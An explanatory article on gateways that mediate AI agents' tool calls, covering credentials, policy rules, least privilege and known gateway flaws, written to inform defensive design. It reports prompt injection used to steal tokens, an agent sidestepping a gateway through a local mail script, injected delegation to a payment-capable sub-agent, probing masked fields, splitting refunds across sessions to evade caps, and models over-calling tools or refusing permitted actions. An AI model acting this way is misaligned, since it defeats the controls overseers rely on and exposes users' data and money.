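# Centralised tool-execution platforms for AI agents: permissions, security and the risks of a shared layer

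## What is a centralised tool-execution platform?

A centralised tool-execution platform is a product or in-house system through which an organisation's AI agents use other software. An agent that needs to read a customer record or post a message sends a request to the platform. The platform checks the request, adds any secret needed to access the other software, carries out the request and records it. The platform provides a shared execution layer, or shared layer, which is the common service that many agents' requests pass through.

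### Agents, tools and credentials

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. A tool call is a request for outside software to read, change or send something. The model writes the tool's name and arguments (a date range, say) in a fixed format. The program around the model reads that text, makes the real request, and adds the answer to what the model reads next. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of how such systems grant permission, counts harmless lookups as tool calls too, because a lookup also uses somebody's authority.

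Most agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools. On request, it lists each tool's name, a schema for its arguments and usually a plain-language description. The model chooses from that list. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to have "proper access controls" but leaves most of the design to whoever builds them.

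Outside software requires proof that a caller is allowed to use it. An API key is a long secret string that a program sends with its requests, and it works for anyone who holds it. An OAuth token is a secret that a service issues after a user agrees to let one program act there on the user's behalf, so the user never hands over a password. Each token carries scopes, which are named sets of actions it permits. Arcade, which sells a tool-execution platform, gives the example of its email-sending tool, which needs Google's "gmail.send" scope. Another Gmail scope covers the entire mailbox, including deletion.

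Agents also write code, which can run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach. One reason for these limits is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads and the model follows it as if it were an instruction.

### An agent that holds its own keys

Suppose a manager asks an agent to find the customers who opened support tickets last week and notify their account managers in Slack, a workplace chat service. The tickets are in Salesforce, a customer database. *The Hidden Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Morag, 2026) uses nearly the same task to show how much work the software around the model must do to carry out a one-sentence request.

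In the simplest build, a developer puts a Salesforce token and a Slack token on the machine where the agent runs. The model writes a call to search for last week's tickets, and the agent's program attaches the Salesforce token and sends it. Salesforce returns the tickets, each with a customer's name and a description of the problem. A second round of calls looks up each customer's account manager, and a third posts the messages. If the Salesforce token has expired, the first call fails until the program obtains a new one, and the developer has to write the code for that. Slack and every other service the agent uses need their own versions of this code.

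Nothing in this arrangement checks a tool call after the model writes it and before it runs. In April 2026, Microsoft engineers writing about MCP described the missing piece as a checkpoint that determines whether a given agent may use a given tool with those arguments at that moment.

The tokens are also stored where the model can easily reach them. Anthropic's own agent service started with a similar design, which put the agent's control program, the credentials and the code Claude wrote in one container. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a prompt injection then "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment" to get the tokens. In the ticket example, an attacker could easily plant an injection, since strangers write the tickets and the agent has to read them.

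### The same call through a shared layer

With a shared layer, both tokens are stored outside the agent. Its program connects only to the gateway, the part of the layer that receives every tool call and determines whether and where to forward it.

The model first needs a list of the available tools. AWS's *Core concepts for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* describes a gateway that merges the tools of all the MCP servers behind it into one list, so that the agent seems to deal with a single server. The list can differ between callers, because the MCP specification allows a server to return only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. A model may therefore never be shown a tool for deleting customers. Long lists are a burden because the model has to read every definition. Composio's *What is a session?* describes sessions in which the model instead gets a handful of general tools, one of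 which searches the catalogue. In the example, the model would search for a way to list support tickets, read the matching definition and write the call.

The gateway now identifies the caller. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a production system in which an employee signs in once through the company's ordinary login. The gateway keeps the resulting token and gives the agent's program a session handle, a string that is meaningless outside the gateway. The program sends this handle with each later call. If the ticket job ran every Monday morning with nobody present, it would use a service account, an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person. All of this happens outside the model, which sees neither the token nor the handle.

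The platform then checks the call against a policy, a set of written rules that allow the call, deny it or send it to a person for approval. Ordinary code evaluates the rules, not the model. The rules can cover arguments as well as tool names, so a company could let the agent post only to internal Slack channels. Simple rules have become easier to apply since July 2026, when the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers released a version of the standard that puts the tool's name in a header of the web request, where a gateway can read it without opening the body. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends evaluating every call outside the agent's reasoning, so that text that influences the model does not change the rules. An allowed call returns its result as usual, while a denied call typically returns an error to the model.

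If a call is permitted, the layer fetches the manager's Salesforce token from the vault, where the platform stores its customers' credentials. If the token has expired, the layer renews it before attaching it to the request. In Anthropic's current design, a separate proxy does this work, and neither the model nor the program that runs the model's loop ever handles the token. If the manager has never connected Salesforce, Composio supplies a link to a page where the manager can grant access. The agent passes on the link in the conversation and continues once the manager has agreed. The model receives the link and confirmation that the connection exists, but not the token.

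Running the tool usually means sending an ordinary web request from the platform's servers to Salesforce, but sometimes it means running code. For example, several hundred tickets would be a lot of text for the model to read, so the agent can write a short program that groups them by customer, run it in a sandbox, and show the model only the grouped list.

A call can fail because Salesforce rejects a request when too many arrive at once, or because a connection drops. Nango, another company that sells such a layer, includes retries and rate-limit handling in its service. When the layer retries by itself, the model receives a slower answer but no error. The layer can instead report the failure to the model. When a sandbox dies in Anthropic's service, Claude receives a tool error and may try again, in which case the service starts a new sandbox. The MCP specification recommends passing on errors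 that a model can correct, such as a date in the wrong format. Retrying a search for tickets does no harm, but retrying a Slack message that was already delivered sends the account manager a duplicate.

The layer can inspect a tool's result before returning it to the model. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source layer, checks responses for planted instructions and for signs that data is being smuggled out. The model then reads whatever passes, which here means text written by customers. Surapani and colleagues observe that a tool is both something an agent needs permission to use and a source of untrusted text. Even with a shared layer, a disguised instruction that passes inspection reaches the model exactly as it would in the simpler build. But it can do less harm, because there is no Salesforce or Slack token nearby to steal and the model's next call must also pass the rules.

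Finally, the layer logs the call. Nango records which agent made the call, for which user, with what input, and what happened. Anthropic logs every model call, tool call and result outside the process that runs the agent. If that process crashes, a new one can read the log and resume from the last entry. A model would not normally see such a log, though in Anthropic's design the surrounding program can fetch earlier events and return them to the model's context. The Slack messages then go through the same steps, with a different credential and very likely a stricter rule, because the agent is sending something.

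Vendors emphasise that these platforms keep credentials away from the model. In Arcade's example, the platform receives an instruction to update a sales record and returns confirmation that it was updated, while the token stays inside the platform. Composio promises that "your application and model receive tool results, not raw OAuth tokens." The published designs support this claim for the model, but it looks weaker for the application. Morag set up a Composio account with a full-access test key, and a single read-only request using that key returned the stored Gmail, GitHub and CircleCI credentials. The separation therefore protects tokens from a misled model, but offers much less protection against someone who has obtained the platform's own key.

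### Who runs the layer, and whose credentials it holds

Some companies build the layer themselves. Kumar and colleagues describe an in-house gateway that sits in front of dozens of MCP servers, which different teams had written in a hurry. Some servers had no authentication, some used one key that every caller shared, and a few had full OAuth. The gateway now handles authentication, and the servers only verify the tokens it issues. It holds the tokens of the company's employees and the keys of its service accounts. Anything an attacker could read or do after taking over the gateway would be limited to what that one company had connected to it.

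Composio, Arcade and Nango are hosted integration services. Their customers are mostly businesses that build agents for their own users, and the vault stores those users' credentials. Someone who connects a Gmail account to a scheduling assistant may be depositing a token with Composio, a name they might have seen only on the consent screen. A single service holds credentials for many tenants, the separate customers whose data and calls it handles. Customers can also run Nango in their own cloud account or on their own machines, so knowing that an agent uses Nango is not enough to tell who holds the credentials.

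Model developers and cloud providers offer the layer as part of a larger agent service. In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic runs the agent's loop, the vault and, by default, the sandboxes. The credentials in the vault belong to the customer or its users. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes a split arrangement for customers who want more control, in which code runs in sandboxes inside the customer's own network while Anthropic still runs the loop. Amazon's gateway can store API keys and OAuth credentials for the tools behind it. It can also route requests to language models, including other companies' models, so an organisation can send its agents' model requests and tool calls through the same gateway.

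With an open-source gateway, the customer gets the code and operates it. One example is agentgateway, a project of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. It joins several MCP servers behind one access point, lets the operator set rules for individual tools, and runs on anything from a bare server to a large cluster. Microsoft's toolkit is available on similar terms and was still in public preview in April 2026. As with an in-house gateway, the credentials stay on infrastructure the customer controls, and the customer has to keep the gateway patched and running. However, outsiders write the code, and many other organisations may be running the same code with the same faults.

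### How many tools there are

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted 177,436 public agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of usage. Stein estimated usage from downloads and could not observe whether agents then called the tools.

A newer study, Tang, Chen and Xiao's *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026), collected 124,267 distinct MCP servers and extracted 1,328,233 tools from their source code, about seven and a half times Stein's figure. Stein drew on two sources and Tang and colleagues on 17 marketplaces, so the ratio doesn't measure eight months of growth. Stein classed 67% of the tools in the earlier count as software-related, while Tang and colleagues put 85% of theirs outside software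 development, but the two studies used different classification schemes and neither share is strong evidence of what the tools are for. The larger total also includes many duplicates. For example, 18 of the tools do nothing but send an email through Gmail, and the 1.3 million tools sort into 58,915 distinct capabilities.

The hosted catalogues are small by comparison. In August 2026 Morag put Composio's catalogue at 1,043 integrations and over 23,000 actions, and by late November the company was advertising more than 1,500 apps. Nango lists over 27,000 tools across a similar number of services, and Arcade lists 7,500 across 81 servers. But each hosted catalogue has a single operator, which also keeps the credentials in the hosted version, while the public tools are spread across more than a hundred thousand separate projects.

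## Why do organisations send tool calls through one layer?

If each agent connects directly to each tool it uses, a company with 20 agents and 30 tools needs up to 600 connections. If everything connects to a gateway instead, the company needs 50, one for each agent and one for each tool. In general, *n* agents and *m* tools need up to *n × m* direct connections, but only *n + m* with a gateway. Adding one more tool to this company would require up to 20 new direct connections, or one new connection to the gateway.

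The figure of 600 is a maximum, since few agents use every tool. But some companies have well over 20 agents and 30 tools. Kodwani and Vlasov (2026), in *How DoorDash Built a Centralized Gateway for AI Agent-Tool Access*, report that the delivery company has more than 200 MCP servers behind its gateway, used by more than 30 agents and services. Connecting them all directly could take 6,000 links, compared with about 230 through the gateway. Uber has over 10,000 internal services, and Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP* describes how, before the company had a gateway, its agent teams built hundreds of one-off integrations in parallel.

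Each direct connection is a place where a security check can be missing or wrong. Aklivity's *Centralized Auth*, the documentation for a commercial gateway, lists some of the ways this happens: a developer checks a token incorrectly, skips the check, or checks it against the wrong issuer. If one connection in a hundred had such a fault, about six in 600 would be faulty, and an auditor might have to read the code for all 600 to find them.

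Checks that were correct when written also go out of date. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, counts five stages in the standard's authentication rules, with revisions every few months. A server built to an early version keeps the old rules until its owner updates it, and with separate connections there may be dozens of owners.

Even with a gateway, 20 agents and 30 tools still make 600 possible pairs, and somebody has to decide which to allow. But one team can write those decisions down in one place and apply them with the same code. The drawback is that a fault in that code can affect every connection.

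### What one company's gateway changed

Kumar and colleagues built their gateway after this problem had become hard to control. A team could set up an MCP server in an afternoon, and some teams left out authentication because they thought of their servers as internal.

The inconsistency between servers caused three problems. Each team set its own rules for who could call its server, so the company had no common authorisation policy. Logs were incompatible or missing, so finding out which user had called which tool on a given day meant comparing records from a dozen systems. When an employee left, somebody had to ask each server team to remove that person's access.

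With the gateway, the company needs one registration with its login system instead of one per server, and administrators can withdraw a person's access centrally. The most concrete result came during a security review, when staff could use a single query of the gateway's log to show what every agent had done for every user in the previous month. Kumar and colleagues write that centralisation also helped when employees left, but they give no example or figures.

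Kumar and colleagues built the system they describe, and their paper is an experience report with no controlled comparison. They do not count unauthorised calls before and after, or measure how long it took to remove a departed employee's access. The report is good evidence that a company can run such a gateway and that audits become easier, but weak evidence that break-ins or mistakes become rarer. It also compares the gateway only with leaving every team to manage alone. A company could instead adopt a shared library for checking tokens and a common log format, and some of the gateway's benefit might come from that kind of standardisation.

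The cryptography was the easier part, because the OAuth standards were mature and the company's login products already supported them. Getting every server team to send its traffic through the gateway was harder. The identity team also had to enable a feature it had never needed, and everyone had to agree that an automated job must not impersonate a human user.

Other companies also had more mundane motives. Snap's *MCP Gateway* describes how engineers first ran most approved MCP servers in containers on their own machines. This became a nuisance once there were more than ten servers, and logins to services such as Jira and Slack expired about once a day. Snap also wanted more control over what agents could do, and it moved to a hosted gateway that now covers more than 60 servers and 1,100 tools. In the week ending 11 October 2026, employees and Casper, an agent that works on their behalf,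 made about 1.6 million tool calls through it. At DoorDash, Kodwani and Vlasov wanted to show each agent fewer tools, since an outside company's MCP server may offer hundreds when a workflow needs five. Both companies are describing their own systems, and heavy use shows that staff find the gateways convenient, but not that the calls are safer.

A central list of tools at least lets a security team see what it has to review. MongoDB's *Fighting Tool Sprawl* (2026) argues for such a list, but concedes that "centralization alone is not a security solution". Public registries of software packages are also centralised, and they still have malicious packages.

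### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

Computer scientists worked out in the 1970s what a central check needs to be trustworthy. Under the principle of complete mediation, a system should check that every access to every object is authorised, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. The principle also gives designers a reason to be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed. This matters for gateways, which often cache tokens to avoid repeated queries to the login system. When an employee leaves, removing their access has to include clearing anything the gateway has cached about them.

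Anderson (1972) turned the idea into a design in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences mostly kept outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user who had a legitimate login and could run arbitrary programs. An agent that has followed a planted instruction poses a similar problem, because it has legitimate access to the system but its next action may be hostile.

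The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a user's program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user is authorised to do. The list can be laid out as a table, with users and programs as rows, resources as columns and the permitted actions in the cells. For a gateway, the rows would be agents and the people they act for, and the columns would be tools.

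Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must always be invoked. If some programs are exempt, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standards.
- It must be tamper-proof, since checks that an attacker can alter are worthless.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

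The commercial systems of the day failed. Anderson's example was GCOS III, a mainframe operating system that suspended its memory checks while running most of its own supervisor code. The system and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, which Anderson considered far too many to verify. Testers had already broken into it several times.

Anderson also thought a system had little chance of being made secure by retrofit. A gateway in front of dozens of existing MCP servers is a retrofit, though a more thorough one than patching each server. Another principle from the same decade, least common mechanism, is to minimise the machinery that all users depend on. A shared gateway makes complete mediation easier but adds more of this machinery.

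### Tampering and size

In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting a command-injection flaw in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*. This type of flaw lets attackers run commands on the machine that hosts the gateway, which may allow them to change its checks or switch them off.

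A second LiteLLM flaw let callers reach MCP tools without a valid key. *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains that the key check failed, but a fallback intended for another login method let the request continue. The developers fixed this in version 1.84.0. The security company Corgea reports that CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September. These cases show that a gateway isn't automatically tamper-proof, though they don't show that every gateway is easy to tamper with.

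The size requirement is also becoming harder to meet in general, because designers keep adding useful jobs to the gateway. DoorDash's gateway identifies callers, checks permissions, limits request rates, adds credentials, merges tool lists, forwards calls and records them. Uber's setup also removes personal information from results. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a proposed architecture for agents running on server clusters, adds a stored fingerprint of each tool's description, so that the gateway can quarantine a server if one of its tool descriptions changes after approval. Each job is sensible by itself, but adds more code to the component that everyone has to trust.

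Guan (2026), in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, found faults in which the gateway checked something other than what the tool received. In one, it applied its rules to the first part of an oversized request and then forwarded the whole request. In another, it could apply one route's rules to a call that travelled over a different route's connection. The developers changed this behaviour in version 1.4.0.

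Guan also describes earlier research in which four gateways, written in different languages, all let a tool's arguments change parts of the outgoing request that they should not have touched. Four separate teams making the same type of mistake suggests that translating between protocols is hard to do correctly. Guan notes that every new backend and protocol version creates more paths through the gateway's controls. The July 2026 version of MCP removes the reusable sessions involved in the routing fault, but agentgateway has to handle both versions because it still supports clients that use the older one.

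Designers can reduce the problem by splitting the work between separate systems. Snap keeps credentials for outside services in a system that its security team owns. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a gateway that sends each permission check to a separate policy engine, which could be small enough to test thoroughly. The engine still depends on the gateway to describe the call accurately, and the first fault Guan describes was a failure to do this.

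### Calls that go around the gateway

A gateway can check only the calls that reach it. In *Your Agent Has a Side Door* (2026), Greenberg retells a conference speaker's story about an agent that had no email tool and bypassed the gateway by writing a script to send the message through the mail program on its user's computer.

Anderson's panel considered a similar case. It thought a system for answering database queries could be reasonably secure even on a machine with weak security, provided that every query was checked and users could only submit queries. That assurance was lost if users could also write programs. An agent resembles those restricted users if it can act only through the gateway's tools, but not if it also has a command line or a logged-in browser. Many coding agents need a command line to be useful.

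Even a designer who controls the whole system can miscount the paths into it. *Governed MCP* (2026) presents an experimental operating system that builds the check into its core. Its author originally claimed that all 123 paths from an agent to the system passed through a check, but withdrew the claim after a recount found 59 paths, 43 of them with a check. All MCP tool calls were checked, but six known gaps remained among ordinary system calls. Few companies publish such counts for their own networks, where the paths are much harder to list.

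Employees set up their own connections to tools, outside any central layer. Cloudflare, which sells a gateway product of its own, found early on that staff were choosing which MCP servers to run on their machines and how to keep them updated. It called this "a losing game" and gave the job to a central team. Public MCP servers add to the problem. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on a study by the security vendor Ox Security of 15,465 MCP servers listed in three public registries. Nearly 16% of the 5,095 distinct hostnames led to machines outside the United States, and over 2% led to no machine at all. Some of these dead names were for sale, so a buyer could impersonate the server that used to be there. The study doesn't measure how often a company's agents connect to public servers without approval.

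Morag comes closer to measuring that. Morag's employer, the security company Cyera, examined its customers' AI integrations and found dozens of organisations with platforms such as Arcade and Composio. Seventeen of the deployments were unsanctioned. Across all the types of AI integration that Cyera examined, more than 10% of applications were both unsanctioned and externally facing. Cyera sells tools for finding such deployments, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious. Morag also doesn't give the total number of platform deployments, which is needed to calculate the unsanctioned share. An unsanctioned platform is a bigger gap than a single unsanctioned connection because it can hold credentials for many services, and it leaves the company with a second shared layer that its security team doesn't know about.

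One remedy is to make direct connections fail. In Kumar and colleagues' design, the internal servers verify tokens that the gateway issues, so a caller who skips the gateway has no valid token. This works for servers the company controls, but it doesn't stop an employee from creating a personal API key at an outside service unless the company can turn that option off.

Companies can also monitor their own networks. In August 2026 Cloudflare released controls that let administrators see MCP traffic inside encrypted company sessions and block connections that bypass the approved path, as PPC Land reports. The controls identify MCP traffic with a heuristic, so they may miss some, and they apply only to traffic the company inspects. If an employee connects a work mailbox to an unsanctioned hosted platform, the platform's calls to the mail service run between two outside companies and never cross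 the employer's network.

Kodwani and Vlasov put more weight on convenience. They think teams will bypass the gateway unless using it is easier than copying a secret into an agent and connecting directly. At DoorDash, a team can register a new server in minutes without filing a ticket.

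## How does the layer decide what an agent may do?

Shared layers enforce a company's rules in ordinary code rather than relying on the agent's instructions, because models don't follow instructions reliably enough to protect money or private data. For example, a model told never to refund more than $100 might still do so.

### Why the check sits outside the model

Microsoft tested safety rules in the prompt as the only safeguard, using 45 adversarial prompts and 15 valid ones. The violation rate was 26.67%, which Microsoft describes as more than one in four adversarial scenarios. That would be 12 of the 45. Even if those 45 were a random sample of attacks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 16% to 41%. Microsoft published the figure to introduce its Agent Governance Toolkit, which checks every call before it runs, so it had an interest in showing that instructions alone do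 badly.

*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a larger test by university researchers, had a similar result. It gave ten models 135 pairs of scenarios. Both halves of a pair contain the same request, but the model should act in one and refuse in the other. For example, the user may have permission in only one half, or the instruction may come from a verified colleague in one and an outsider in the other. A model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Without any information about sources or permissions, the models carried out both requests in 55% of pairs and got 5.8% of pairs right. They could hardly have done better, since the two halves looked identical without that information. The four open-source agent systems that Siu and colleagues audited also give their models little or none of it.

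The researchers then labelled the author of each document and listed the user's permissions, and the share of correct pairs rose to 49%. Software that blocked every unauthorised call would raise the share to 63%. In the remaining 37%, the model failed to do something it had permission to do. When it gave a reason, it most often said the data was sensitive. An outside check can only block calls, so it doesn't help with these failures.

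Models also make unnecessary tool calls when nobody is attacking them. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in areas such as banking and healthcare. A model asked for an account balance, for example, might also fetch the transaction history. All seven made more calls than the request required, by about 0.7 on average. Precise requests caused almost no excess, and vague ones caused the most. The benchmark counts anything beyond the user's literal words as excess, so users might have welcomed some of these calls.

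AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor. Surapani and colleagues agree that the final check belongs outside the model, though they add that better training still reduces the number of bad calls that reach the check. They also note that a check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass than one at a gateway. The gateway may have only the tool's name, the arguments and the caller's identity, and often has no record of which document led the model to make the call.

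### What a rule can limit

Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Surapani and colleagues apply it to agents at five levels. For an agent that answers support tickets, they could look like this:

| Level | What the rule limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Which tools the model can find | The list has no tool for deleting customers |
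| Call | Whether the agent may use a tool at this step | The agent may issue a refund only after looking up the order |
| Argument | The values in the call | A refund may not exceed $100 |
| Data | What the tool returns to the model | The layer removes card numbers from customer records |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent inherits | A sub-agent that summarises tickets cannot issue refunds |

Hiding a tool is easy but insufficient. A model may produce the tool's name anyway, so the gateway also has to reject the call.

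Limiting the data that tools return to an agent can make a large difference. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe a proxy they built at the data company Redpanda that applies rules to both calls and results. In one experiment, they added its controls step by step to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With rules about calls and records only, 46.7% of trials ended without a leak or a forbidden change. Removing sensitive fields from the records raised this to 69.4%. Masking other fields and restricting what the agent could write raised it to 88.6%, and masking patterns such as credentials inside free text raised it to 100%. In many of the failures at the early steps, the agent was allowed to read a record that also contained something it should not see.

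Sub-agents need explicit limits because the agent delegating the work may not pass on its own limits. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that is only allowed to read invoices. It follows an instruction planted in a message and hands the job to a finance sub-agent without mentioning the read-only limit. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so it can make a payment.

### Roles and attributes

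The simplest way to write these rules is by role. An administrator defines a role such as "support assistant", lists what it may do and assigns agents to it. The list is easy to audit, but it is too coarse for many decisions because a role either grants a permission in every case or not at all. Whether an agent should open a customer's file, for example, may depend on who manages that customer, whether a ticket is open and how sensitive the file is.

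Attribute-based rules refer to such facts directly. Many of the systems in this section use Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a Cedar rule as having an effect (permit or forbid), a principal (who is acting), an action, a resource and optional conditions. A call is allowed only if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. *OpenKedge* (2026) has a rule that forbids an agent from updating a record if a person changed it within the past hour and the agent's trust score is below 0.8.

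These rules depend on trustworthy facts. Suppose a company allows larger refunds when goods arrive damaged. If the model fills in the reason for the refund, a planted instruction can make it write "damaged". Surapani and colleagues warn about models supplying the attributes that are supposed to restrain them. The company could instead take the reason from a warehouse record that the agent can't edit. The refund amount is less of a problem, even though the model writes it, because the layer sends out the same amount it checked.

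Evaluating the rules is fast. *ARACDE* (2026), which adds attribute-based checks to databases, measured about 0.5 milliseconds with one Cedar policy and 1.6 milliseconds with either ten or 10,000. Writing and maintaining 10,000 policies would be harder than evaluating them.

Companies can combine the two approaches. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes using the role as an upper limit on permissions, narrowing them for the current task, and forbidding certain combinations of tools. In Redpanda's proxy, the data owner sets the upper limit, and teams that build agents can only tighten it. The owner therefore doesn't have to trust every team's policy, but a mistake in the owner's rules affects every agent.

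### A refund policy and its gap

Here is a small policy for an agent that issues refunds. The software reads it from the top and stops at the first line that applies.

```
when an agent calls issue_refund(order, amount):
    if amount <= 0:      deny
    if amount <= 100:    allow
    if amount <= 500:    hold until a person approves
    otherwise:           deny
```

The first line is there because a negative refund would be a charge. A refund of $80 goes through at once, one of $350 waits for a person, and one of $900 fails, no matter how persuasive the text that led the model to request it. Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so a layer has to add the option of holding a call. *OpenKedge* does this by marking certain rules for human review.

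The layer checks each call against the policy separately. An agent can therefore issue twenty refunds of $100, totalling $2,000, without anyone's approval, although the policy would block a single refund of $501. A planted instruction could cause this, as could a customer who has worked out the threshold and repeatedly requests refunds below it.

### Limits on sequences of calls

The obvious fix is to keep a running total and hold any refund that would bring the past day's total above $500. The sixth refund of $100 would then wait for a person. Cedar can't express this rule on its own because it is stateless by design, as *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes. In the summer of 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar with rules that can refer to an agent's earlier calls. AWS's own policy service supports Dogwood.

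Even a simple rule that caps a total is easy to get wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) retells an AWS example with a $5,000 cap, in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive before any has finished. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because the total is still zero at each check, whereas a rule that adds up requests blocks the third.

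A bigger gap, documented in AWS's *Temporal policies*, is that the history covers only one session and goes back at most 24 hours. The caller supplies the session's identifier, and a new session starts with an empty history. Even with the $500 rule, an agent could refund the same $2,000 without approval by issuing five $100 refunds in each of four sessions. A company can have trusted code, rather than the model, assign the identifiers, but an agent that talks to many customers may still need a separate session for each one.

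A total across all sessions requires a counter that every copy of the gateway shares. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (2026) points out that the facts can change between Cedar's decision and the action that follows it. For example, two copies of the gateway could both read a total of $400 and each allow another $100, bringing the total to $600. The company also has to choose what to count. Twenty refunds to one customer look suspicious, but the same number spread across twenty customers may be normal. A company-wide cap would catch both, but it would also stop legitimate refunds after a faulty batch of products.

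Rules about history also take longer to evaluate as the log grows, and the log contains sensitive data. Cedar's automated analysis tools can't be used on policies that include these rules, according to InfoQ.

Running totals deal with repeated use of one tool. Agents can also do harm by combining tools, for example by reading a confidential file and then sending an email, when either call would be fine alone. In April 2026 Microsoft stated that its toolkit did not yet check calls in combination. A Dogwood rule could forbid messages to outsiders after the agent has read confidential data, but it would only cover combinations its writer had thought of. It would also block harmless messages unrelated to that data.

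*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) tracks the data an agent handles. It runs each command in a disposable sandbox and records which files the command reads and writes. If an agent copies a sensitive inventory into an ordinary report, the report becomes sensitive as well. The agent could upload the report before the copy but not afterwards, even if the data passed through several temporary files on the way. On two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs.

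That scope leaves out attacks that break no data-flow rule, and runs that involve systems Tether can't trace in detail, such as databases. A shared layer sends many calls to services run by other companies, where it can't observe files and processes the way Tether does. The layer could label the results it receives, but it would have to guess how the model used them.

An agent can also work out private information from results that are individually harmless. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that combines a calendar, location data and a list of contacts to infer a relationship that none of them reveals alone. They count limiting this type of aggregation among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation. In one of Redpanda's trials, an agent had no permission to see email addresses but could still filter searches by them. It tried one fragment after another and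 learned about the addresses from the number of matching rows.

### Why the smallest permission is hard to find

Least privilege also requires someone to work out what a task needs, and OAuth scopes are too broad to express this. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a scope covers a type of action, such as making transfers, while a user wants a particular action, such as sending $100 to Bob. The resulting token lets the agent send other amounts to other people. Adding finer scopes doesn't solve the problem, because amounts and recipients combine in too many ways. Some values are also unknown when the user gives consent. To transfer a quarter of an account's balance, for example, the agent first has to look up the balance.

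Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, found that some tasks have no single smallest set of permissions. Xu used Google's and Microsoft's tables of the operations each permission allows, which cover 517 Google APIs and Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 and related services.

Let *M(s)* be the set of operations that permission *s* allows. An agent that receives a set of permissions *F* can carry out every operation in *A(F)*, the union of *M(s)* over all the permissions in *F*. A task *T* is also a set of operations, and *F* is sufficient for it if *T ⊆ A(F)*. *F* is smaller than another set of permissions *G* if *A(F)* is a proper subset of *A(G)*. If *A(F)* and *A(G)* each contain an operation that the other lacks, neither *F* nor *G* is smaller, so a task may have more than one minimal sufficient set of permissions.

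Reading the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, is one such task. The scope "bigquery" allows 286 operations in 10 services. The scope "cloud-platform.read-only" allows 565 operations in 27 services, but by Xu's count only 61 of these change anything, compared with 144 for "bigquery". A company mainly worried about leaks might choose "bigquery", and one worried about damage might choose the read-only scope.

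Xu found no single smallest set for 3.2% of the Google tasks and for 29.8% to 33.3% of the Microsoft tasks, depending on the type of access. The 33.3% figure comes from only 24 tasks. Xu generated the tasks from the way the companies group their operations, not from records of real agents, so real agents might encounter the problem more or less often.

Permissions that allow the same task can differ greatly in what else they allow. For one Microsoft task, the agent could use a permission that reaches 355 endpoints or one that reaches 11, although Microsoft assigns both to its highest privilege level. Xu also asked six models to pick the option that granted the least additional authority. They chose a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. In 22.1%, however, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one.

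Agents seem to do worse without such a clear instruction. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a benchmark of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time.

### Systems that narrow permissions to the task

*Progent* (2025) was an early system for limiting an agent to the calls its task needs. It wraps the agent's tools in ordinary code that checks every call against rules about tool names and arguments. The rules can also specify what to do when a call is blocked. A language model can write rules for each user request and update them as the work proceeds. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that a tool result with planted instructions may lead the model to relax the rules when it updates them.

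Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) designed *MiniScope* to avoid both hand-written policies and a model in the enforcement step. It works out which OAuth scopes contain which others, finds a set that covers the task while minimising a cost function, and asks the user to approve it. Xu notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether this set is unique, and suggests showing the user the alternatives when it isn't.

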